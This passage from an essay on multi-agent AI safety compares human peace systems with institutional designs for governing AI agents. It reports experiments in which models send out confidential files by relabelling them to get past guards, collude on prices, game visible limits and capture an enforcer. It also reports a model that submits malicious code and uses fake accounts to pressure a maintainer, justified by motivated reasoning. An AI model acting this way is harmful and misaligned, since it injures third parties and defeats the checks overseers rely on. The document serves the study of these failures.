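Filling in the missing parts can also change what agents do. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) put language models in charge of a confidential file. A specialist at another organization offered a better result than one inside the agent's own, but the file could be sent out only with approval or after authorized removal of sensitive content. With no rule in their instructions, the models sent the file out improperly in 46 of 384 runs. A brief rule reduced this to 27. A detailed rule, which explained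 among other things that ordinary changes to the file did not lift the restriction, reduced it to zero. A version that added the file's original permission record led to 7 violations, so more text was not always better. The runs were short, with at most six actions each.

### Turning a Xingu norm into a clause

The Xingu peoples believe that aggression against neighbors is immoral, but this belief leaves most of the five parts largely unspecified. The table gives an example of a clause for an AI agent based on this belief.

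| Part | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Who | Any agent running on this model, and any agent it starts or directs, whoever it works for |
| May, must or must not | must not |
| Which act | damage, take over or use another party's systems, data or accounts without the owner's permission, or deceive or threaten anyone in order to do so |
| Conditions | at any time and toward anyone, including parties with no connection to the task. The agent treats a party as real unless its operator has confirmed otherwise. If attacked, it may refuse, disconnect, repair its own systems and report the attack, but not strike back |
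| Or else | the operator suspends the agent, reviews its work and informs the injured party |

The hardest part is deciding what counts as aggression. Fry's definition of war covers only killing between communities, which hardly applies to an agent that moves data and money. Nobody in the Xingu treats the wrestling or the dart game as an attack, because both sides have accepted the rules. Under the draft, whether an act is aggression therefore depends on whether the other party has agreed to it. An agent may outbid a rival in an auction that both have entered, or probe a company's defenses at the company's request. The Semai would also count some refusals as aggression, since they believe that refusing someone's request for food puts that person in danger. A clause based on this belief might require an agent with spare computing capacity to share it with any agent that asked. The draft doesn't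 count refusals, but a developer might include them where the other party has no alternative, for instance when an agent controls access to a patient's records.

Accusations are another difficult case. Xinguans regard accusations of sorcery as antisocial, and an accusation could once get a man killed. If reporting another agent's mistake counted as aggression, agents would cover for one another and their human overseers would learn less. The draft allows reports, but it forbids deception only when it is used to get at someone's systems or data, so it would not forbid a false report meant to get a rival agent shut down. A developer would need to add a second clause to forbid that.

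Nonwarring societies also differ on who counts as a neighbor. The Xingu norm protects peoples inside the system, who have at times fought the tribes outside it. A literal copy would protect agents on the same platform and leave everyone else open to attack, which would make collusion easier. Nunuku's law protected everyone the Moriori met, and the draft follows it. Applying the law to AI agents raises a new question, which is whether one can wrong an agent at all or only the people it works for. The draft avoids this question by protecting systems, data and accounts, all of which have human owners.

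The Semai told proudly of shooting the Sumatran invaders, whereas the Moriori elders ruled out fighting back. The draft allows defense but not retaliation, partly because attackers often work through hijacked computers, so an agent that strikes back may damage a bystander's machine. But the draft also forbids an agent to disable another agent that it sees deleting a hospital's records, even when a report would come too late. The Daasanach age-sets, by contrast, did use force to prevent violence when they beat young men to stop them from going to war.

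Finally, believing that aggression is immoral doesn't settle what to do when someone in authority orders it. The words "whoever it works for" give the clause priority over the operator's instructions. Without them, a client could cancel the norm with a one-sentence instruction.

### What developers ask for now

Anthropic's constitution already answers some of these questions. In the January 2026 version, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing its interests. Claude should be courteous to other AI agents as long as they are courteous too, and may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent. These statements have an actor, a "must not" or "should",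 an act and some conditions, but they don't define harm in detail and have no "or else".

The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec treats other agents mainly as a question of authority. Instructions from another agent or a tool have no authority by default. The model should also stay within the scope of action its user has agreed to and avoid unapproved side effects. This protects outsiders indirectly, because an attack on a stranger's computer would be an unapproved side effect.

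Unlike Crawford and Ostrom, Askell and colleagues use words such as "virtue" because, as they explain in the current preface to the constitution, they expect Claude to reason with human concepts. A broad word such as "considerate" can cover situations that no clause lists, but it gives two graders more room to disagree. A developer can combine the two approaches, using broad language for most conduct and a precise clause for the few acts that matter most. Askell and colleagues also explain that the constitution is for Anthropic's general-access models and that some specialized models don't fully fit it, so a norm may not apply to every agent even within one company.

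### Conditional and unconditional non-aggression

An unconditional norm forbids an agent from attacking anyone, whatever they do, while a conditional norm lets it attack those who attack first. A developer might want the condition because it makes raiding much less rewarding, as the raiding game shows. Over ten meetings with a neighbor that always raids, an agent that never raids gets nothing and the raider gets 50. An agent that keeps the peace once and then raids in return gets 9, and the raider gets 14.

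But a conditional norm requires the agent to recognize an attack, and agents make mistakes. Suppose two agents each have a 1 percent chance per meeting of doing something that looks like an attack, and neither ever forgives one. Their chance of getting through 100 meetings without a conflict is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. Agents that forgive an occasional offense do better, though they still have to judge which offenses were accidents.

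Recent experiments suggest that cooperative agents would often meet partners who exploit them. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark of several social dilemmas, recent language models consistently defected when they played only once. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites two 2025 studies with similar results. In one, models optimized for stronger reasoning cooperated less, and in the other, reasoning models became free riders when asked to contribute to a common fund. It adds that prompting or training models to be prosocial helps only where providers and users choose to do it. Huang and colleagues estimated λ for five models that were not told to be selfish or prosocial, and only the λ of GPT-4o, the oldest, was clearly above zero. They also warn that a single selfish agent can make a cooperative group collapse, and that it gains more than the others if it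 is the only one exploiting them.

These results concern agents that exploit others by withholding cooperation rather than by attacking them. In the raiding game, "keeping the peace" means both refraining from attack and leaving oneself open to it, which makes unconditional peace seem very damaging to those who keep it. An AI agent can often separate the two. It can refuse to break into anyone's systems while refusing to share data with, extend credit to or trust the promises of a partner that has cheated it. The best design may therefore be to make non-aggression unconditional but let cooperation depend on how the partner behaves. The constitution comes close to this. Under it, Claude should not harm third parties, but its courtesy to other agents depends on their behavior. With this design, the agent's user is harmed when security measures and refusals don't stop an attacker.

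### Agents that disagree about what is fair

Two agents can both want to cooperate and still fail. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

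An agent whose developer wants the highest total payoff will choose Bach, where the total is 5 rather than 4. An agent whose developer wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will choose Stravinsky, where that player gets 2 rather than 1. If these two agents meet, both get nothing, even though neither is selfish or trying to cheat. If they instead chose by tossing a fair coin that both could see, they would get 3 and 1.5 on average. This would maximize the product of their average payoffs, which is a third standard of fairness. But the agents have to agree to use the coin, and they could struggle to, as the Wanggulam struggled to agree on the size of a payment.

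Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive agents, which can act on more than one idea of fairness depending on what the other side does. In their experiments, such agents cooperated significantly more. They also point out that the more readily an agent adapts to another's idea of fairness, the more its counterpart gains by insisting on whichever idea suits it best. An agent that rarely adapts is harder to exploit but will miss more agreements. A specification that tells an agent to "be fair" should therefore also cover how to proceed when the other side has a different reasonable view.

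A group could also settle on a norm by voting. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated groups that lived off a shared resource, such as a fishery. The language-model agents had no table of payoffs, so they had to learn from experience what overfishing does. In each round, agents decided how hard to fish, could give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent, and learned how some of the others fared. Each then proposed a rule in ordinary language, and they voted. All the agents received the winning rule for the next round and judged for themselves who had broken it.

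The resource grows fastest at half its maximum. If the maximum is 100 tons and the growth rate is 0.4, a stock of 50 tons grows by 10 tons a round, so ten agents can take one ton each indefinitely. Gupta and colleagues found that models differed systematically in how well they formed norms and sustained the resource, and that punishment and learning from others could lead different models to cooperate. They first checked the simulation with simple programmed agents, whose cooperation faded after the researchers switched punishment off.

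The programmed agents suggest that a written norm alone may not last. They copy agents that have done better with probability 1/(1 + e^(−δD)), where D is the other agent's lead and δ is how strongly success attracts imitators. If δ is 1 and an overfisher is 2 ahead, an agent copies it about 88 percent of the time. Restraint a developer builds in at the start can therefore disappear if agents keep learning from one another and overfishers do better. Language models don't copy each other's settings like this, but they do receive information about who is doing well. A vote also doesn't protect outsiders, because agents could agree on a rule that suits everyone except the people who buy their fish.

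### Whether a stated norm governs conduct

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The exercise ran with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

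The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, shows that the model could correctly answer that an attack would cause harm and still carry it out. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and edited the summary the model used to track its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But with all 16 included, it still attacked in every run they observed. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause harm.

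Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One of its arguments was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model finish its task, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as the two alignment problems behind this and similar incidents. Motivated reasoning also strengthens the case for unconditional norms. A model pursuing a task may use invalid arguments to justify any exception that a norm contains, so the draft clause has the operator, not the agent, decide whether a target is real.

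The incident is strong evidence that knowing an act is harmful doesn't stop a model from doing it. It is weaker evidence against norms, because the 16 edits were facts about the maintainer, not prohibitions. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still too many for an unambiguous instruction, but the prohibition worked better than the 16 facts had. Because the instruction was part of a working summary rather than learned in training, the experiment doesn't show how well a trained norm would hold.

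Task difficulty may matter too. Abdullah X's models never broke the detailed rule, but they had only a few steps to take. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, developers should train and test norms on tasks where the agent has already failed several times and an attack looks like the only way to succeed.

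Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Newer Anthropic models did so far less often. When a model didn't go through with an attack, the researchers read its reasoning to see why it stopped.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
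|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |

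The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mostly because it ran into obstacles, so its zero rate is poor evidence that a norm restrained it. Opus 5.5 also never attempted one, usually reasoning that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. Among OpenAI's models, the newer ones attacked more.

Anthropic's newer models may also have improved partly because they suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently in real use. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard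 to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

Even if the whole improvement is real, the earlier arithmetic about raiders also applies to agents. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 0.3 percent chance of attacking in a situation like this one, the chance of at least one attack would be about 95 percent. AISI draws a similar conclusion for its own tests and wants the test environment to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

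## The case for building institutions around AI agents

Supporters of institutions for AI agents want outside rules, monitoring, sanctions and dispute settlement to keep the peace among agents, whatever those agents value. Much of their evidence concerns collusion, which can arise even when every agent does what its owner asked.

### Collusion without a rogue agent

Two profit-seeking agents selling for rival firms can both earn more if neither undercuts the other. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), pricing agents running on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to coordinate. In a simulated auction, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, while pressure from an authority figure increased it. Reading the agents' written reasoning is not enough to detect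 collusion. In one experiment, the model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level.

Tests of single agents can miss this problem. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group of models can fail even when each follows its own rules. A clause against aggression would not help either, because a seller that charges a high price is not attacking anyone.

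### The governance graph

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose to put the rules in a public file outside the agents and attach consequences to them. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, training gives an agent norms, and the file adds the "or else" that turns them into rules. Its core is a governance graph, a map of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. The four-state version works like this:

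1. Every agent has a current state, which is active, warning, fined or suspended. The state determines what the agent may do and what it pays.
2. A program called the Oracle watches public records, such as prices and message logs, for signals of a breach that the file lists.
3. When a signal appears, a program called the Controller checks whether the file permits a move from the agent's current state. If it does, the Controller moves the agent, for example from active to warning.
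4. The new state brings its sanction. A fine lowers the agent's earnings, and a suspension shuts it out for a time.
5. The agent can return to good standing. A warning or suspension may expire, and a fined agent can earn credits through good conduct.

A permanent log records each step. The simplest graph has two states, active and suspended, so a small pricing anomaly brings the same penalty as a cartel. Adding states allows milder responses to minor breaches, but it also means designers can get more settings wrong.

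Pierucci and colleagues argue that an institution is much easier to check than the agents in it. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, any of which might behave badly together, whereas with an institution, a designer has one graph to verify and a hundred standings to track. This probably overstates the reduction in work, because the designer still has to know how much agents could gain by breaking the rules, which depends on who is in the market. The paper's proof also covers only the case where one agent breaks the rules while all the others comply, so it doesn't cover collusion, which takes at least two.

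### The market experiment

A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tests the proposal in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Language models ran two firms, each of which made two products and could produce up to 100 units a round. The model running each firm saw prices, quantities, profits and market shares from up to 30 past rounds and kept notes for itself, but could not message its rival. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that models in this setting divided the market between them.

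Under the settings from that earlier study, the firms earn more by dividing the market. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' combined output of that product. Firm 1 makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price is then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800, while buyers get fewer units at a higher price.

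A firm that broke this arrangement by also selling 20 units of its rival's product would earn 2,000 that round. The game has the same structure as the raiding game, so the same formula gives the threshold: the two firms can sustain the division if they value the next round at least 36 percent as much as the present one. Repeated dealings can therefore support a cartel for the same reason that they support peace between neighbors.

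Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the ungoverned condition, the firms had only their instructions to maximize long-run profit. In the constitutional condition, the prompt also prohibited them from coordinating, dividing the market or restricting output. In the institutional condition, the Oracle checked for synchronized changes in output, unusually rigid output, specialization and market concentration. The Controller could warn a firm, take 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profits for a round, or suspend it. Each round, both firms received a notice with their standing and advice on how to recover it.

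Like a fine on a raider, the penalty must be large enough that its size multiplied by the chance of imposing it is at least the gain from the breach. In the example above, dividing the market brings an extra 356 a round. A fine of 35 percent of 1,800 is 630, which removes that gain if the institution imposes it in at least about 56 percent of rounds. With a fine of 100 percent, the institution would have to impose it in only about 20 percent of rounds.

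The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which made six pairings. With 15 runs per pairing, each condition had 90 runs.

The researchers measured collusion by how far the firms had divided the market. Specialization is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the mean. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. Each measure's excess is its proportional increase over the value expected under competition. In the example, complete division raises specialization from 0.27 to 1, an excess of about 2.7, and concentration from 0.54 to 1, an excess of 0.86. The researchers combined the two excesses into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A specialization excess above 1.5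 or a concentration excess above 0.8 is enough for tier 4.

| Outcome | Ungoverned | Constitution in the prompt | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Specialization excess (higher of the two firms) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Concentration excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

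Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. For the collusion tier, the institution's effect was 1.28 compared with no governance and 1.21 compared with the constitution. For specialization it was about 1.5 in both comparisons, and for concentration it was 1.05 and 0.92, respectively. The mean collusion tier fell in all six line-ups. If the institution had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 1 in 32.

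The threat of punishment alone did not achieve this. No run reached tier 0, even though the institution acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

Two features of the design make the effect hard to interpret. First, the notices advised firms to diversify across products, and the tier measures diversification. Some of the improvement may come from the advice rather than the fines, and none of the three conditions included the notices without the fines. Second, the Oracle monitored the same measures that the researchers used to score the outcome. A firm could satisfy the Oracle and score well by making small, equal amounts of each product, which would still keep prices high. Total profits were 16 percent lower than in the ungoverned runs, but the fines account for part of that difference.

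### What a constitution in the prompt stands for

The constitution in this experiment was a notice that the models read while playing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn against confusing it with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models trained not to collude.

The constitution was also a weak version of a written rule. It prohibited market division but told each firm to choose the quantities that maximized its own profit, and dividing the market does that. The researchers tuned the institution in pilot runs, whereas the constitution was a single fixed text. The constitution lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. These results suggest that a short prohibition doesn't reliably stop agents whose instructions give them an incentive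 to break it.

In Abdullah X's confidential-file experiment, a detailed rule in the prompt eliminated violations without any enforcement. But those models had a permitted alternative that was nearly as rewarding, since they could ask for approval and earn 9 points instead of 10.

The same experiment tested guards, software that checks each action before it takes effect. One guard checked only the file's current label and let through 22 violations in 384 runs. In all 22, the model had first removed the visible restriction by relabeling or reformatting the file. Another guard checked the original permission, which the model couldn't change, and let through no violations, although models attempted one in 51 runs. In 44 of those runs, the model then finished the task by a permitted route.

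### Hadfield's legal infrastructure

A governance graph works inside a market that somebody already runs, but agents on the open internet have no such operator. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined the agents built on OpenClaw, open software whose users' agents find and deal with each other online. Ruan derived 64 functions from a sociological theory of what a society needs and found that at most 19 percent had any publicly documented basis. The percentage depends on the theory, but it reflects a simpler finding that developers had built payment and communication tools and almost no active governance.

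The legal scholar Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments have focused on which rules to adopt and neglected the means of making and applying them. She proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government confidentially how they built and tested each model. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, much as employers check that an applicant may legally work. This would spread enforcement across thousands of buyers. If a serious danger emerged, the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. A similar register of agents would show whom to sue when an agent causes harm.

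Hadfield's other proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a regulatory market. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to work out the tests and requirements that achieve it. Each AI company would choose one of them as its regulator. The idea responds to a shortage of knowledge in government, since most knowledge about advanced models is inside the companies that build them.

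Others have proposed ways to settle disputes. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, describes a register whose highest tier requires a bond (money posted in advance) and a contract that provides for dispute resolution. There is some evidence for requiring a bond. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents colluded less when they would lose a deposit if caught.

### Councils, mediators and courts

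Several functions of human peacemaking have a counterpart in these designs.

| Function | Among people | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A known forum | the Iroquois Council of Chiefs, the Semai town meeting | a public rule file, a register, an arbitrator named in the contract |
| A neutral third party | mediators in the dispute over the Åland Islands | a program or organization that belongs to neither side |
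| Graded penalties | gossip, then avoidance, then fines | warning, fine, suspension |
| A way back | restitution, burying weapons | penalties that expire, credits for good conduct |

The evidence from AI agents is perhaps best for the third party. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reviews earlier experiments. In the CoopEval benchmark, contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation did. In a simulated marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

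The Cournot market experiment left out other parts of human practice. Its fines did not compensate the buyers, as restitution would have, and firms had no chance to contest a case, as people can explain themselves in a Semai meeting. Firms might have needed that chance, since a firm can specialize simply because one product is cheaper for it to make. An institution for real markets would need to give firms a hearing, probably before a person.

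### Who detects and punishes

Human groups often leave punishment to their members, but this may not work for AI agents, which probably need a dedicated enforcer. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, the option to fine one another raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) ran the game with language models and found that the same option slightly lowered contributions.

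Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested enforcement in a simulated town where ten agents running on a Grok model could work, vote, steal, intimidate, punch and set fire to buildings. Witnesses' reports led to a proven case 42 percent of the time. When a shared record held a signed entry for every action, the rate rose to 92 percent. But agents reported only about a third of the crimes, and offenders committed further crimes against those who reported them.

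Punishment had no visible effect on the main offender, an agent called Anchor whose profile included an instruction to create conflict. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The penalties were too small for this to be a fair test of deterrence. By the researchers' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points, which was less than the gain. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when proof was certain and 28 when it depended on witnesses. They may have responded to the higher chance of proof, or to the prompt that told them about it.

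Blocking crimes in advance worked better than punishing them. When software blocked every criminal action, no crime occurred, no matter how often Anchor tried. This can work only for acts that a program can recognize. Software can block a command to steal, but to block excessive prices it needs a limit that defines "excessive."

Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and who act at unprecedented speed and scale. The governance graph partly addresses this, because the Oracle checks agents' public results rather than their reasoning and runs as fast as the market. But a human hearing would still be slow, so the institution would have to suspend agents before the hearing and correct any mistakes afterward.

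### Gaming and capture

An agent that knows the threshold for a penalty can stay just below it, and one that knows the limit on a resource may request the full amount even when it needs less. In another experiment by Abdullah X, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and no agent could get more than 30. Among self-interested agents that needed less than 30, none of 256 requests was for exactly 30 when the limit was hidden, and 7 were when it was visible. Among agents told to maximize everyone's welfare, the number rose from 2 to 16. Adding a one-sentence norm, which asked agents to request only what they needed, brought both numbers back to zero.

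Capture is the more dangerous failure, because whoever controls an enforcer can use it against everyone else. In a later version of the simulated town, the agents belonged to three organizations, one of which, the host, ran the platform. While the host was honest, no crimes occurred. After the researchers programmed it to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. No agent proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it.

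The same cheating achieved nothing when each organization kept the record and checked every action itself. Two of the three researchers had designed the protocol behind this shared record, and the tests included only one cheating organization. The shared record makes capture harder but doesn't rule it out. Under the researchers' rules, two dishonest organizations could still convict a member of the third, and any organization could block the others' legitimate actions.

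Using AI systems as supervisors would not remove the problem. Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervisors can share the biases of the agents they watch, or collude with each other. Hadfield's regulatory market has a version of this problem, because companies that choose their own regulator have a reason to choose a lenient one. The scheme therefore depends on a government willing to withdraw licenses.

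### Conscience and reputation

People often obey rules because they would feel ashamed to break them or would lose their neighbors' respect. Pierucci and colleagues deliberately leave such motives out, because AI systems may lack reliable equivalents. They think this strengthens the case for institutions, since compliance must then depend entirely on formal penalties.

Human institutions also depend on the values of the people in them. A court needs witnesses who come forward and judges who refuse bribes, often when nobody would find out if they didn't. If AI agents fill these roles, their values matter too. Sanctions also work only on an agent that cares about what it stands to lose. And Huang and colleagues found that agents can do well without enforcement when they adopt an agreement together. Institutions can make agents' values matter less, but the claim that they work whatever those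 values are is too strong.

### Institutions in the peace systems

If institutions matter this much, they should be stronger in peace systems than in other societies. Fry and colleagues found no significant difference, though their sample was too small to rule out a real one. Some peace systems apparently had almost no institutions, which counts against the view that peace requires strong ones.

The measure also doesn't account for an institution's purpose. If Glowacki is right that the same organization serves both peace and war, we would learn little about peace by counting councils, even if councils with the right rules prevent wars. This means that how well a register or a court keeps the peace among AI agents depends on the rules it applies.

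The need for institutions may also depend on scale, as it did for the Blackfoot, who appointed police for their large hunting camp but not for their small bands. A few agents run by one company may need as little policing as a band. An open network of agents with thousands of owners is more like the hunting camp, although no one has tested the comparison.

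## Whether a wider shared identity ends hostility or moves it outward

People can try to give groups that might fight a common identity instead of policing them. The social psychologists John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner developed this idea as the common in-group identity model. People tend to treat members of their own group better because they belong to it, a tendency called in-group favoritism. The model predicts that if the members of two groups come to see themselves as one larger group, they will extend this favoritism to each other. They can keep their old identities, as the Mohawk and Seneca did in the Iroquois League. Fry and colleagues cite research by Dovidio and Gaertner as evidence that an overarching identity reduces hostility and prejudice and makes groups more cooperative.

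The model relies on people continuing to favor their own group, so it gives no reason to expect better treatment for anyone outside the larger group. On a more pessimistic view, a common enemy usually creates the larger group, whose members then stay at peace with each other while fighting outsiders. Glowacki's point that a strong group identity helps people mobilize against others supports this view. Both sides can accept that a shared identity reduces fighting among the people it covers, but they disagree about whether it reduces hostility overall or only changes who suffers from it.

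### The wars of peace systems

In the mid-seventeenth century the Iroquois destroyed or scattered the Huron, Petun, Neutral and Erie, neighboring peoples with related languages and similar ways of life. The Iroquois fought partly over furs and hunting grounds and partly to replace their dead. A grieving family could ask warriors to bring back captives and adopt some of them in place of the person it had lost. Missionaries in the 1660s estimated that adopted captives made up most of the population in some Iroquois villages.

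The League's members had given up raiding one another, so they had to take these captives from other peoples. Their peace may have redirected some raids instead of preventing them. But epidemics and the European trade in furs and guns also drove these wars, and too little is known about earlier raids to say how many the League redirected. The League also admitted some outsiders peacefully, including the Tuscarora, who became its sixth nation in the early 1720s after colonists and their allies had defeated them in North Carolina.

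The Xingu peoples are more inclined to despise outsiders than to fight them. Gregor described how they call the tribes outside their system "wild Indians" and cite those tribes' violence as an example of how not to behave. The comparison supports the norm against aggression, because a Xinguan who attacks a neighbor is acting like a wild Indian. But it also makes it easier to think that the norm doesn't protect wild Indians. Outsiders could still join the system. The Trumai, who reached the region only in the nineteenth century, now trade with the other villages as part of it.

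The statistics give the pessimists only limited support. Across the 46 cases that Fry and colleagues coded, a stronger overarching identity had a weak but statistically significant negative correlation (−0.251) with ethnocentrism, the belief that one's own group is superior. However, the coders looked at each society together with its neighbors, so their scores may mostly reflect attitudes toward people whom the shared identity already covered. Identity had no significant correlation with warlike norms, rituals or leadership. Peace systems had weak warlike norms on average, but they varied much more than the comparison cases (a standard deviation of 1.036 against 0.547), so some probably had strong warlike norms.

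### Unity through an outside threat

Fear of outsiders helped to unite the Swiss cantons, the Italian states and the United States, and the Italian and American unions later fought outsiders they had feared. Georgia's neighbors included what George Washington called "powerful tribes of Indians", whose presence helped to unite the American states. The United States fought Native nations, including some of these neighbors, for most of the following century, even while the states were at peace with one another. Italy went to war with Austria, the enemy it had united against, within a few years of unification.

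A group that forms in response to a threat doesn't have to remain hostile to outsiders. Switzerland, for example, has fought no foreign war since it became a federal state in 1848. A shared enemy also isn't enough to unite people, since the Waorani had common enemies and still feuded with each other. A list of successful unions leaves out the threatened neighbors who failed to unite, so it probably overstates how often danger brings people together.

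The threat that unites groups might not have to be another people. Fry and colleagues ask whether climate change, ecological collapse or pandemics could unite countries as foreign armies once did. Such a danger would give everyone a reason to cooperate without creating an enemy, but Fry and colleagues give no example of a peace system that began this way.

### Boundaries inside Switzerland

Groups may also live in peace because they have room to run their own affairs. Rutherford, Harmon and colleagues tested this idea on Switzerland's language and religious groups in *Good Fences* (2014). Their theory predicts peace where groups are thoroughly mixed, because no group is large enough to claim public places. It also predicts peace where groups are well separated and govern themselves. Violence is likely in between, where a group is large enough to impose its customs on a town square but outsiders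 keep breaking them.

The researchers mapped census data for 2,634 municipalities. They scored each point on the map by comparing a group's share of the population inside a circle about 24 kilometers across with its share in the surrounding area. The score is high where one group is surrounded by another. Mountains, lakes and political borders lower it by cutting off the people on the far side. The researchers expected violence where the score exceeded a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, a range that also fit reports of violence in the former Yugoslavia.

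| Groups | Boundaries counted | Highest score without them | Highest score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | mountains and lakes | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Religion | cantons | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Religion | cantons and the self-governing districts of Graubünden | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The highest remaining score for language was in the north of the canton of Bern, where the Jura mountains only partly separate French speakers from German speakers. This is also the one area of Switzerland with a recent history of serious violence over language, including arson and bombings. The Swiss responded by creating a new canton, Jura, in 1979. In the former Yugoslavia, borders matched where the groups lived in Slovenia and Macedonia, whose border areas stayed peaceful, but not in the more violent areas.

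The Swiss half of this test is fairly weak because it includes only one violent area. The cantons' borders also already separated many Catholics from Protestants in 1847, yet the cantons fought a civil war that year. Rutherford and colleagues apply their theory to violence between communities, not to war between governments, and borders may prevent the first without preventing the second.

The study is evidence against the idea that groups have to merge. The Swiss belong to one country while each canton controls many of its own affairs, which fits Fry's description of an overarching identity held in addition to local ones. The study doesn't show that mixing causes conflict, since the theory also predicts peace in well-mixed places.

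### What makes AI agents favor their own group

Psychologists have known since Henri Tajfel's experiments around 1970 that people favor their own group even when they know the groups are meaningless. Researchers have repeated these experiments with language models and found that a label alone makes the models strongly favor their own group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, shows that this result depends largely on how the published experiments were designed. The model divided points between two others and could keep none for itself, so it gave up nothing by favoring its group.

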